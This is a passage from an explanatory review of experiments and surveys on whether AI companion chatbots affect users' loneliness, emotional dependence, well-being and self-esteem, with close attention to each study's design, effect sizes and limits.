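The team also calculated trends in liking and wanting the AI for each participant, because averages can hide differences between people. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Liking rose while wanting fell for 13.8%. For the remaining 23.0%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the team treated as a sign that dependency was forming.

This pattern was more common among people with warm chatbots, with an odds ratio of 1.28. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and they are hard to picture, so the team converted the ratio into a "number needed to harm". Epidemiologists use this figure for the number of people who must be exposed to a risk before one more of them is affected:

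number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk if exposed − risk if not exposed)

Suppose, for illustration, that 21% of people with a cold chatbot show the pattern. Their odds are 0.21 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.266. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.340 for people with a warm chatbot, which is a risk of 0.340 ÷ 1.340, or 25.4%. The difference of 4.4 percentage points is about one person in 23 (1 ÷ 0.044). So of every 23 people, about six would show the pattern with a warm chatbot, compared with about five with a cold one.

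The combination closest to real companionship had a larger effect. Kirk and colleagues found one extra case for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot, compared with people who debated politics with a cold one.

"Harm" is a strong word for what the study counted. The classification depends on the direction of the two trends, not their size, so a participant whose liking fell from 71 to 70 and whose sadness rose from 30 to 32 would be in the dependency group. Participants could be in that group without having cancelled plans or tried and failed to stop. The figure of 23 is also statistically fragile. It had a p-value of 0.025 in a one-sided test, which looked only for an increase. A two-sided test would have given about 0.05, the usual threshold. The evidence for the figure of 11 is stronger, with a p-value of 0.002. Both figures compare one kind of chatbot use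 with another, so neither estimates the risk of using a chatbot compared with not using one.

### Warmth and well-being

Warm chatbots did not detectably improve well-being more than cold ones, even if people became more attached to them. Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month, and combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The estimated difference in emotional health between warm and cold chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. A change of 0.05 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. The difference in social health was also too small to distinguish from zero.

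That is good evidence that an AI's warmth makes little difference to the average adult's well-being over a month. It is much weaker evidence about vulnerable people, because serious harm to five participants would barely shift an average of nearly two thousand. Warm chatbots did improve people's mood during conversations, by about 2.5 points out of 100 relative to cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

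The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the warmth. People who discussed their emotions finished the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. Fang and colleagues similarly found that participants given a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything. Yet emotional conversations may not have done any harm. Kirk and colleagues also compared their participants with people who had only one session. Those who talked about emotions were no worse off, and those who debated policy were slightly better off, so a month of debating policy may be mildly good for people. This comparison is less secure than the others because the team did not assign people at random between the one-session study and the month-long one.

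Fang and colleagues also reported that participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not randomise how long people talked, so the experiment does not establish that longer use caused these outcomes. In AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, Fang asked whether loneliness increased use or use increased loneliness, and said that answering this would take further research. Across the whole study, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The study had no group that did not use a chatbot, so these changes could have come from the holidays or the season.

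### Adding AI to ordinary life

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, ran one of the largest tests of whether people are better off talking to a chatbot at all, which comparisons between chatbots don't answer. They asked a randomly chosen half of their sample of French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual, which for some people included using AI. The sample had 12,365 people, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

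After four weeks, participants who had daily conversations were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the others. They also ate dinner alone more often and spent less time with friends and family. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant, so a company relying on users' ratings would not have noticed these problems.

The size of these effects matters, because a trial with thousands of participants can detect tiny ones. In their *Pre-Analysis Plan*, Fréget and colleagues expected about 8,000 people to finish the trial after 20% dropped out, and calculated that they could reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. If answers to a life-satisfaction question scored from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2 points, that is about an eighth of a point. A trial this large could therefore find a statistically clear change that no single participant would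 notice.

However, the trial may understate the effect of the conversations. The main analysis compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other, including people who ignored the request. The request substantially raised personal use of AI, but if, for example, it changed the behaviour of only half the people who received it, the effect on them would be about twice the difference between the groups. Compliance is hard to verify because participants kept their own count of the days they talked to an AI and the researchers never saw the conversations.

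Dropout could bias the result in either direction. The harm would look too small if people made gloomy by the conversations stopped answering surveys, and too large if contented people left the AI group. Fréget and colleagues found no difference in dropout between the groups in a pilot study of 1,000 people and planned to test for one in the main trial.

They had also recorded rival predictions in advance. Daily conversations might help people put their worries into words and give them the confidence to see friends, or might encourage them to brood and replace some of their human company. The results fit the second pair of predictions. In the plan, they also said that an AI might take the user's side in a quarrel, making it harder to patch up. Fréget told Osmonbekov that he could imagine a conversation prolonging someone's rumination and leaving them less inclined to go out, but this was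 a guess about the cause.

The effect may also have come mostly from the task rather than the AI. Anyone who spends part of each day going over their feelings and problems might become lonelier, even if they write in a notebook. A third group that kept a diary would have helped to separate the two effects. Without such a group, the French trial shows that asking people to have these conversations made them worse off on average, but not that talking to a person or writing in a diary would have been better.

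In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and checked daily screenshots to make sure they did. By the end, the groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players after one week and after two, but the difference had disappeared by day 21.

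This finding of no effect is compatible with the French result. Only 155 people completed the study, and groups of about 78 are large enough to reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more. An effect several times larger than the smallest one Fréget and colleagues could detect might easily have gone unnoticed.

People who wanted company at the start saw Replika as more human-like (a correlation of 0.40), whereas people who were lonely at the start did not. This refines the theory that lonely people look for human connection in things, since wanting company now seems to matter, rather than a general lack of it. Those who saw Replika as more human-like also said it had affected their relationships more, usually for the better, but they scored no higher on a standard questionnaire about their social lives. Either the questionnaire missed a real improvement or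 people who feel close to a companion overestimate how much it helps their other relationships.

### Taking AI away

Zhao and colleagues instead asked active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. People who stopped for fourteen days became less lonely than people who stopped for one day (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03). The fourteen-day group also met more people face to face and spent more time socialising.

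Few of these people had been using ChatGPT as a companion, and 84.4% said they used it most often for productivity. Without AI, some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to it. An employee who cannot ask ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet may ask a colleague instead, and the two may end up having lunch. If so, AI can make people lonelier even when they have no emotional attachment to it, by removing small reasons to talk to each other.

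The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after participants had gone back to AI, and was if anything larger (−0.16). If AI use itself causes loneliness, the loneliness would be expected to start returning by then. New habits or acquaintances could explain why it did not. Expectations could also have played a part, since people who know they are giving up AI for two weeks may make a special effort to see friends.

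### Relief that does not build up

The most favourable findings come from much shorter experiments. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person. It also helped more than participants expected. The team built a caring chatbot called Jessie on GPT-3, an early language model. Jessie paused before answering, displayed a notice that it was writing and kept the last 40 messages in memory.

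How much the chatbot Jessie eased loneliness depended largely on its manner. Knowledge at Wharton reports that a deliberately useless version had no effect, and a helpful but unempathetic one had a small effect. The friendly, empathetic version had the largest effect, after a single 15-minute conversation. The chatbot also eased loneliness when the team asked people to talk to it for 15 minutes every day for a week.

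In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the relief from loneliness that a pleasant conversation can bring lasts after it ends. They recruited 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, some texted every day with a supportive chatbot, some texted with a randomly chosen fellow student, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

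Texting with the chatbot improved students' mood straight away, much as texting with a person did. But PsyPost reports that after the two weeks, the chatbot group was just as lonely as the journal group. Only the students who had texted with another student were less lonely than before. 404 Media reports that students sent between eight and ten messages a day to either kind of partner, so those who texted with another student had not simply chatted more.

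*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) reports that the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathy does not explain why it was less effective. Students were more likely to respond with empathy when they were texting a person, and Li suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it to feel less lonely. That fits the complaint that a bond with an AI is one-way, though the experiment did not test this explanation directly. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend, sit next to you in a lecture and introduce you to other people, which matters a great deal to someone new to campus. When the study ended, the students with human partners were the most likely to keep texting.

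Another trial found that Replika could reduce loneliness in severely lonely college students. PsyPost reports that researchers randomly divided 120 of them into two groups, and loneliness fell in the group that used the app. These students followed a detailed plan that included sharing their emotional state regularly, completing psychological assessments and getting help with academic work. The plan may have helped as much as Replika did. Guingrich and Graziano used the same app but gave their participants no prompts, and probably few of them were as lonely at the start.

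### How far the comparisons explain the conflict

The table sets out what each of the main experiments compared.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Length | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm AI with cold AI | 4 weeks | Attachment; emotional and social health | More attachment to warm AI; no difference in health |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice with text; personal with open topics | 4 weeks | Loneliness; emotional dependence | Voice slightly better after adjusting for time spent; personal topics slightly lonelier but less dependent |
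| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal AI conversations with ordinary life | 4 weeks | Loneliness; life satisfaction; dinners alone | All worse with AI conversations |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika with word games | 3 weeks | Loneliness; social health | No difference |
| Zhao and colleagues | Fourteen days without AI with one day without it | 2 weeks | Loneliness; time with people | Less lonely and more sociable without AI |
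| Li and colleagues | Chatbot with a fellow student or a journal | 2 weeks | Loneliness | Fell only with a fellow student |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Caring chatbot with a person or other activities | 15 minutes, or daily for a week | Loneliness around the time of the chat | Fell about as much as with a person |

Most of these results could be true together. If a daily personal conversation with a chatbot made people slightly lonelier over a month, however warm or cold its manner, Kirk and colleagues would find no difference in well-being between the warm and cold versions, because both groups had the conversations. Fréget and colleagues would find the harm, because their comparison group did not have them. The word-game study would be too small to detect it. A chatbot could still lift people's spirits for the fifteen minutes that De Freitas and colleagues studied.

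But the studies' results don't differ only because they compared chatbots with different things. Li and colleagues and De Freitas and colleagues both compared a chatbot with a person, and only one team found the chatbot as good. The most likely reason is that one team measured loneliness after 15 minutes and the other after two weeks. A chatbot may be as pleasant to talk to as a stranger for 15 minutes, but over two weeks the stranger can become a friend, which the chatbot cannot.

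The British and French results are the hardest to reconcile. The people who had a single session with Kirk and colleagues' chatbot and then went about their normal lives for a month are a fair approximation of the French comparison group. Yet at the end of the month, their emotional health differed by only 0.01 standard deviations from that of participants who had discussed their emotions with the AI every weekday (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.07). That interval excludes a decline of 0.06, the smallest that the French trial could reliably detect.

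Several differences between the studies might explain this. The British participants had short, paid sessions with a chatbot chosen by the researchers and picked their topics from a menu, whereas the French participants used whatever tool they liked for as long as they wanted. The two teams also used different questionnaires. If only one of the results is right, it is more likely to be the French one, because Fréget and colleagues randomly assigned people to have the conversations or not, while the British comparison between one session and a month of sessions was not randomised.

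Neither trial links harm to attachment. In the British trial, warmth increased attachment but left well-being unchanged, which is evidence against attachment quickly harming the average adult. In the French trial, well-being fell, but Fréget and colleagues did not plan to measure attachment to the AI, so brooding or missed dinners could explain the fall just as well.

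## Surveys and long-term studies of users

The longest of these experiments ran for four weeks, but many people keep a companion for much longer. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, half of whom had been using it for more than a year. These users decided for themselves when to chat and what to chat about. Surveys like this also reach people whom researchers could not responsibly assign to a month with a chatbot, such as those who are thinking about suicide. The weakness is that participants chose to use a companion, and those who do may have been unhappy to begin with.

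### Who was already unhappy

Self-selection occurs when people sort themselves into the groups that a study compares, and reverse causation occurs when the supposed effect is really the cause. Both are likely here, since loneliness is an obvious reason to look for company. Suppose people who turn to a chatbot for companionship start with an average well-being of 4.0, and the chatbot raises it to 4.2. If other users average 4.7, the companionship users will score half a point lower in a survey, even though the chatbot helped them.

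Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing people with similar traits, such as age or relationship status, but they can only do this for traits they have measured. Zhang and colleagues had no record of how their participants felt before they first used Character.AI.

Surveys of current users also miss people who have stopped using a companion. One study accepted only Character.AI users who had more than a month's experience and had used at least three different chatbots. This excluded people who felt worse and deleted the app after two weeks, which makes companions look better than they are. It also excluded people who soon made friends and lost interest in the app, which makes companions look worse, and nobody knows which group is larger.

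### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues measured well-being by averaging answers to six questions, on life satisfaction, good moods, bad moods, loneliness, social support and belonging. They used regression to estimate how much well-being differed between people who were alike on the other things measured. Participants who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots scored 0.48 lower than those with other reasons (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). Similarly, single people scored 0.47 lower than people in relationships in the same analysis.

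Three of the six questions are about a person's social life. People who came to Character.AI because they lacked company would score lower on those almost by definition, so some of the gap may only reflect why they came.

People who used chatbots more intensely had higher well-being, scoring 0.27 higher for each standard deviation of intensity. But the intensity scale measures more than time. According to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, it also includes questions about whether people are proud to tell others that they use chatbots and whether they would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available. A person who is proud of a hobby probably feels fairly good about life in general. When the researchers repeated the analysis using donated chats to identify companionship, the link between intensity and well-being disappeared.

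The researchers also report that the gap between companionship users and others was wider among intense users, and wider among people who were more willing to confide in chatbots. It is easy to picture lonely people sinking as they chat more, but the coefficients do not show that. Among people with other main purposes, each standard deviation of intensity went with a score 0.30 higher, and each standard deviation of self-disclosure with a score 0.08 higher. For companionship users, the corresponding figures are:

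intensity: 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

self-disclosure: 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30

Companionship users who chatted intensely reported about the same well-being as those who did not. Intense use was associated with higher well-being among other users, which widened the gap between the two groups. However, companionship users who confided more reported lower well-being.

Even that result doesn't show that confiding in a chatbot harms users, because people who were already unwell may have confided more. Among the donated conversations in which users disclosed more, 60.8% dealt with emotional distress and 18.0% with suicidal thoughts. Some users described mental health problems that predated their chatbot use and went back to childhood trauma, and one recalled foster parents who called them "bad".

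Zhang and colleagues found lower well-being among companionship users whether they identified these users by stated purpose, by the words people used to describe the relationship, or by the content of their chats. The findings on intensity and self-disclosure are much less secure because they appeared only when the researchers identified users by stated purpose.

### Stated purpose and actual use

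Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51.0% described their relationship with chatbots in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who chose another purpose, 46.8% used such words. Asking users only for their main purpose may therefore miss most of those who have some sort of relationship with a chatbot.

The multiple-choice figure probably undercounts companionship users because participants could choose only one answer. Someone who opened Character.AI mostly for fun, but was also fond of one character, had to choose entertainment. The figure from the open question probably overcounts companionship users. Participants described the relationship in a few keywords and were given "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples. Two of these are companionship words, and a participant in a hurry could copy one.

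The well-being gap also changed with the definition. It was 0.48 for people who had come mainly for companionship and 0.32 for the larger group who described a relationship. This could be because unhappy people are the most likely to seek out a chatbot for company, while many contented people gradually come to call one a friend. It could also be that chatbots do more harm the more central companionship is to a person's use.

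Zhang and colleagues used one language model to summarise each donated Character.AI conversation and another to sort the summaries. They found emotional and social support in 80.3% of sessions and romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%. But people use Character.AI largely for fiction, and it is easy to mistake a character's troubles for the user's. In one of the supplement's examples of emotional support, a user asks "a wise and experienced being" for the strength to carry on a legacy during "an ongoing conflict", which sounds more like part of a fantasy quest than a real request for help.

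Human checkers agreed with the models' classifications 93% of the time, so the models applied the categories much as people would. But this agreement doesn't show whether users who wrote "I feel so alone" were describing their own feelings or those of a character they were playing.

### Who donates their chats

Only 237 of the 1,131 participants, about one in five, donated their chats, contributing 4,664 sessions and more than 464,000 messages. Donors received $20 on top of the $4 for the survey. They had to install a browser extension and share private conversations, though they could first remove anything sensitive.

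Donors had used Character.AI for longer than non-donors, were more often single and more willing to confide in chatbots, and had lower well-being. They also used chatbots less intensely. (According to the supplement's text, they used them more intensely, but its table shows the opposite.) The logs therefore overrepresent people who are unhappy and willing to confide in chatbots, and probably underrepresent the conversations that even those people would want to keep private.

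To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and adjusts the results accordingly. They based the estimate on length of use, gender, age and relationship status, but left out self-disclosure and well-being, which were both clearly linked to donating. The adjustment may therefore have removed only part of the bias. It also applies only to the regressions, not to simple percentages such as the 80.3% of sessions that involved emotional support. That figure comes from chats that 237 people were willing to share, and Character.AI's millions of other users may be quite different.

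### How the press reported the study

Some accounts of the study presented an association as an effect. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* reported that people with limited social networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". The researchers questioned each person only once, so they could not compare loneliness before and after. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) suggested that the relationships may reinforce loneliness for some users. That may be true, but the researchers state that their data cannot establish cause.

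The causal reading also came from Diyi Yang, who led the research and told Stanford that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". Some of her participants described becoming more withdrawn. Their accounts deserve attention, but they cannot show how those participants would have felt without the chatbot.

The published coefficients contradict another statement in Stanford's article, that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small social networks. Each standard deviation of intensity went with well-being 0.25 higher for someone with an average number of friends and relatives to confide in, and 0.36 higher for someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller. Zhang and colleagues also did not find that the lower well-being of companionship users depended on the size of their network.

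People with few confidants were generally much less happy and slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. The chance of such use was about three percentage points higher for people whose network was one standard deviation smaller. These two findings may explain the idea that isolated people are an especially vulnerable group. Isolated people are over-represented among companionship users, which is a good reason to worry about them, but the findings don't show that chatbots affect them worse than anyone else.

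### Following the same people for a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months to find out whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Every four months, they asked participants how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that between 26% and 30% had done so in each survey.

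In its simplest form, the reasoning behind such a study uses two equations:

isolation in May = a × isolation in January + b × chatbot use in January

chatbot use in May = c × chatbot use in January + d × isolation in January

The method is useful because the top equation includes January's isolation. If b is positive, people who used chatbots more in January were more isolated in May than others who had been equally isolated in January, so their earlier isolation can't be the whole explanation. If d is positive, people who were more isolated in January went on to use chatbots more than others who had started from the same level of use. Both b and d can be positive.

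Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. This cycle could repeat several times in a year, although average chatbot use did not rise.

However, the finding that chatbot use predicts isolation is based on a single question. When Folk and Dunn used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. So the evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

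There are several possible reasons for the discrepancy. Chatbots may affect only the emotional isolation part of loneliness, in which case a scale that also covers other things would dilute the effect. A measure that hardly moves in four months also leaves little change to detect. Or the result for the single question may be a fluke, because answers to one question vary for many reasons and, as Folk and Dunn stress, their analyses were exploratory, with no decisive test fixed in advance. A randomised trial by Zhao and colleagues makes a fluke somewhat less likely, since people who gave up AI assistants for longer became less lonely, but few of them had been using AI for company.

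### Where repeated measurement fails

Of the 2,149 adults who answered at least one of Folk and Dunn's surveys, 979 answered all four. Dropout could have biased the result in either direction, as in the French trial.

Lasting differences between people are harder to deal with. A shy man who has used chatbots heavily and felt isolated for years may drift a little further from his friends each month because he is shy. In the top equation, that drift would count as an effect of the chatbot. A better method compares each person with their own average to test whether they feel more isolated than usual after using chatbots more than usual. The man's shyness is present in every survey, so it largely cancels out.

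*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* describes a study that surveyed students three times. The researchers first tried a model that separates out lasting differences between students. Such models need a lot of data, and this one did not converge, meaning that the software could not settle on an answer. They then used a simpler model. In its results, students who felt more supported by AI were later less lonely, but they were also later more anxious about social situations, and the anxious students became lonelier. Neither path can be counted as an effect of the chatbot, because the simpler model did not separate out lasting differences between students.

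Comparing people with themselves does not account for events that change both their mood and their chatbot use, so Folk and Dunn asked about upheavals such as moving home, breaking up with a partner and becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that none of these was followed by more chatbot use, which counts against a break-up being the whole explanation. The finding does not rule out causes that the researchers did not ask about, such as a slowly deepening depression, which has no clear date to report on a questionnaire.

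The gap between surveys also affects what a study can detect. If a chatbot left someone lonelier for a week, a survey four months later would probably miss it. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. At a single point in time, those who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier and, in turn, had lower well-being. This pattern did not appear over the six months. The researchers suggest that the effect may be short-lived, but the result is equally consistent with ChatGPT having no effect and lonely people simply asking it for advice more often.

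The same study also shows why a link over time should be interpreted cautiously. Using ChatGPT for programming did predict a decline in well-being. Few people would expect debugging with an AI to be worse for them than confiding in one, and because the researchers examined seven kinds of use, this result could easily be due to chance. Programmers' well-being may also have declined over the six months because of their jobs.

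### Surveys in which users were happier

Some surveys find higher well-being among companion users. Atsushi Nakagomi and his colleagues at Chiba University analysed a survey of 14,721 Japanese adults, 291 of whom used companion apps. The university's *対話型「AIコンパニオン」の利用が主観的ウェルビーイングを高める可能性* (2026) reports that these users rated their life satisfaction and happiness about a quarter of a point higher, on scales from 0 to 10, than people who did not use AI. Their sense of purpose was nearly half a point higher. People who used AI only for tasks such as searching and summarising showed no clear difference from those who did not use it.

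The association was stronger among lonelier people, and strongest among those with a moderate number of friends. One explanation is that people who have some friends but want more company benefit most from a companion. The estimates are rough because splitting 291 users by loneliness or number of friends leaves small groups. Even for companion users as a whole, the lower end of the confidence interval for life satisfaction was 0.003, barely above zero.

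This survey found the opposite of the American one but has the same weakness. The press release's title translates as "use of conversational 'AI companions' may raise subjective well-being", which implies causation. The survey cannot show that, according to a later passage in the release. Self-selection could easily make companions look beneficial. A lonely man who downloads an app in the hope of feeling better may already be more hopeful than an equally lonely man who does not.

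The Japanese and American findings are compatible because Nakagomi's team compared companion users with people who did not use AI, while Zhang and colleagues compared Character.AI users with one another. Companion users could be slightly happier than non-users on average even if those who came mainly for company were the least happy of the users. The Japanese team also counted only companion apps, so people who confided in ChatGPT could have been placed in a comparison group.

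Liu and colleagues surveyed 612 companion-app users in China and found that stronger attachment went with higher well-being (0.41 standard deviations for each standard deviation of attachment) and less loneliness. This is compatible with the American study, in which Zhang and colleagues measured intensity with a scale that included missing the chatbots if they disappeared, which is close to attachment. Higher scores on that scale also went with higher well-being. Both samples left out people who had given up their companions.

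### Who becomes dependent

Emotional dependence is linked to worse outcomes than companionship or attachment. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a study from Guangzhou, China, found that older people who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not, particularly if they had few human ties. Among the companionship users, however, the more dependent were lonelier than less dependent people who used the AI equally often and had similar social networks. Frequency of use alone may therefore be a poor warning sign.

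It is harder to establish which users become dependent. In the survey of 666 Chinese users that linked dependence to seeing the AI as human-like, Liu and colleagues found that lonelier users were only slightly more dependent (a correlation of 0.19). This link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how human-like the AI seemed and how well it met users' psychological needs.

Loneliness may still matter. Lonelier people were more likely to say that the AI met their needs, and people who said so were more dependent. If loneliness makes a chatbot more satisfying, and satisfaction leads to dependence, then holding satisfaction constant would hide this indirect effect of loneliness. A single survey cannot show whether events happened in that order.

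Liu and colleagues also proposed that a satisfying companion is riskier for lonely users. Across the whole sample, the link between having their needs met by a companion and being dependent on it was stronger for lonely users (0.41) than for others (0.23). But among the 583 people who mainly used one of five named companion apps, including Replika and Character.AI, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The whole-sample result depended heavily on 83 people who used various other products. The pattern was similar for people who worried about being abandoned by those close to them, but the researchers described that analysis as exploratory.

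The link with seeing the AI as human-like is therefore better supported than the link with loneliness, though its direction is still uncertain. Liu and colleagues recruited through online communities for companion users, which probably have many members who are both devoted to their companions and inclined to talk about them as if they were human.

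## Studies of self-esteem

Many researchers have measured how lonely or unhappy users of AI companions are, but few have measured their self-esteem. The studies that measured self-esteem mostly involved people with no particular bond to an AI, and they used scales that do not all measure the same thing.

### How researchers measure self-esteem

The most common measure is the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale. It has ten statements, such as "On the whole, I am satisfied with myself" and "At times I think I am no good at all", and people mark how much they agree with each, usually on a four-point scale. Researchers reverse the scores for the negative statements and average all ten. The statements concern how people see themselves in general, so the scale mainly measures trait self-esteem. A person's score should not change much from week to week.

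Researchers measure state self-esteem by asking about a particular moment. In *Social exclusion increases interpersonal distance through need threat*, participants who had just played a computer game rated statements such as "I felt good about myself during the game". Questions like this can detect a change within minutes, but the change may disappear within hours. *The Role of Likes* (2023), a study of social media, quotes an earlier researcher's complaint that work on online feedback had measured only momentary changes, so nobody knew whether they lasted. The same complaint applies to most experiments with machines.

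Some surveys ask users whether a companion has helped or harmed their self-esteem. The answers record what users believe changed, which may differ from what actually changed. For example, a man who downloads a companion in the month he gets a promotion could credit the companion for a rise in self-esteem that came from the promotion.

### Self-esteem as a gauge of acceptance

In the 1990s, the American psychologist Mark Leary and his colleagues proposed that self-esteem works as a "sociometer", an inner gauge of how far other people accept us. On this theory, a drop in self-esteem is a warning of disapproval. Early humans who lost their place in the group often died, so it would have helped to notice disapproval early and make amends. *Softening the Blow of Social Exclusion* similarly explains the pain of being ignored as a signal to people that others find them undesirable.

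Sociometer theory's predictions about AI companions depend on whether being accepted or rejected by a machine affects self-esteem. If it does, a companion that rejects or insults a user should lower her self-esteem. If it doesn't, a companion could still lower her self-esteem by taking up time she would have spent with people whose approval does affect it.

Two other routes to harm have less to do with acceptance. A user might compare her abilities with the AI's and feel inferior, or the AI might flatter her until she overrates herself. Unlike the other routes, flattery may raise self-esteem, and the harm comes from the gap between what she thinks of herself and what she can do. The five routes are rejection, insult, unfavourable comparison, replacement of human approval, and flattery.

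### Rejection

In *The bionic blues*, Nash, Lea and colleagues (2018) tested how rejection by a robot affects self-esteem. Participants played the board game Connect 4 with a human-sized robot. Afterwards, the robot told some of them that it would like to see them again, told others that it would not, and gave the rest no feedback. Those it rejected had lower self-esteem than both other groups, but those it accepted had no higher self-esteem than those who received no feedback.

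A fuel warning light works the same way, coming on when the tank is nearly empty but doing nothing when it is full. Most people arrive at a laboratory feeling reasonably well accepted, so a robot saying it wants to meet again may add little to that feeling.

Experiments with a computer ball game support the same conclusion. A participant and two other characters throw a ball to each other on screen until the others stop throwing it to the participant. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes a version by Zadro and colleagues in which being left out lowered people's self-esteem even when they knew they were playing against a computer and the other characters were following a script. Knowing that a companion is a program may therefore give a user little protection against feeling rejected by it.

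Social exclusion can have a large effect on self-esteem. In *Effects of social exclusion on following the gaze of others*, excluded players averaged 11.9 on a measure of threat to self-esteem, compared with 9.6 for included players, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. But *Effects of experimental ostracism on cortisol, autonomic regulation, and affective states* reports a face-to-face version of the game in which excluded adolescents received 11% of the throws, compared with 34% for the others. The excluded adolescents felt far more ignored, but their self-esteem was no lower.

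Extra attention seems to do little for self-esteem. *Avoidant attachment attenuates the need-threat for social exclusion* describes a ball game in which players who got more than their fair share of throws had no more secure self-esteem than players who got a fair share. Among people who are uncomfortable with closeness, the extra throws made self-esteem less secure. If the same applies to conversation, a companion that gives a user a great deal of attention may not raise her self-esteem much, and may lower it if she prefers some distance.

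None of these people had a relationship with the machine that rejected them. The closest thing to a test with attached users was unplanned, and came when Luka removed erotic content from Replika after the Italian authorities intervened. Guingrich and Graziano (2023) recount in *Chatbots as social companions* that some users who had been in a romantic relationship with their companion then found it calling their suggestions gross and distasteful. For some the change felt like a real break-up, but there are no self-esteem scores from before and after it to show whether they also felt worthless.

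### Insults

An insult should activate the sociometer at least as strongly as a polite refusal to meet again. Some users' chat logs contain abusive messages from companions, but the experiments on self-esteem have not included any, partly for ethical reasons. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) considered the case for comparing a friendly chatbot with an unfriendly one, but warned that a cold or dismissive chatbot might harm participants.

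Indirect evidence suggests that people would take an AI's insult less seriously than a person's. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 600 employed Americans to imagine arriving late for work at a bookshop. The participants heard a recording of a rude supervisor and wrote about how it made them feel. They then all heard the same supportive message, which half believed came from a co-worker and half from an AI. Those who believed it came from an AI worried less about being judged. They scored 3.00, against 3.45 for the others, on a five-point scale that Leary had developed before he proposed sociometer theory.

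The difference also appeared when 448 people described a bad encounter of their own in a live conversation with either a chatbot or a person (1.39 against 1.74). But all these participants received support. Someone who does not expect an AI to judge her may be more shocked when it calls her pathetic. The players in Zadro's ball game felt worse when they were left out, even though they knew that nobody had chosen to exclude them.

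Attachment could make a chatbot's insult hurt more. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked to a warm chatbot for a month became slightly more inclined to think that AI is conscious. If people dismiss a machine's opinion because they think the machine isn't conscious, attached users have less reason to dismiss it.

### Unfavourable comparison

People often feel worse about themselves after upward social comparison, psychologists' term for comparing oneself with someone more successful. A user who has spent a week writing a poem might feel inferior to a chatbot that can write a decent one in seconds.

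*It's better than me* reports a survey of 121 adults. The researchers expected people who often used tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini to have lower "performance self-esteem", meaning confidence in their skills and competence. They found no significant link and concluded that current chatbots may not pose a significant threat to this kind of self-esteem.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A survey of 121 people can reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.25 or more, so it could have missed a modest link. How often people use a chatbot is also a poor measure of how often they compare themselves with it. An accountant may have ChatGPT tidy her emails every day without ever comparing herself with it. Using an image generator just once may make an illustrator feel much worse about her own work.

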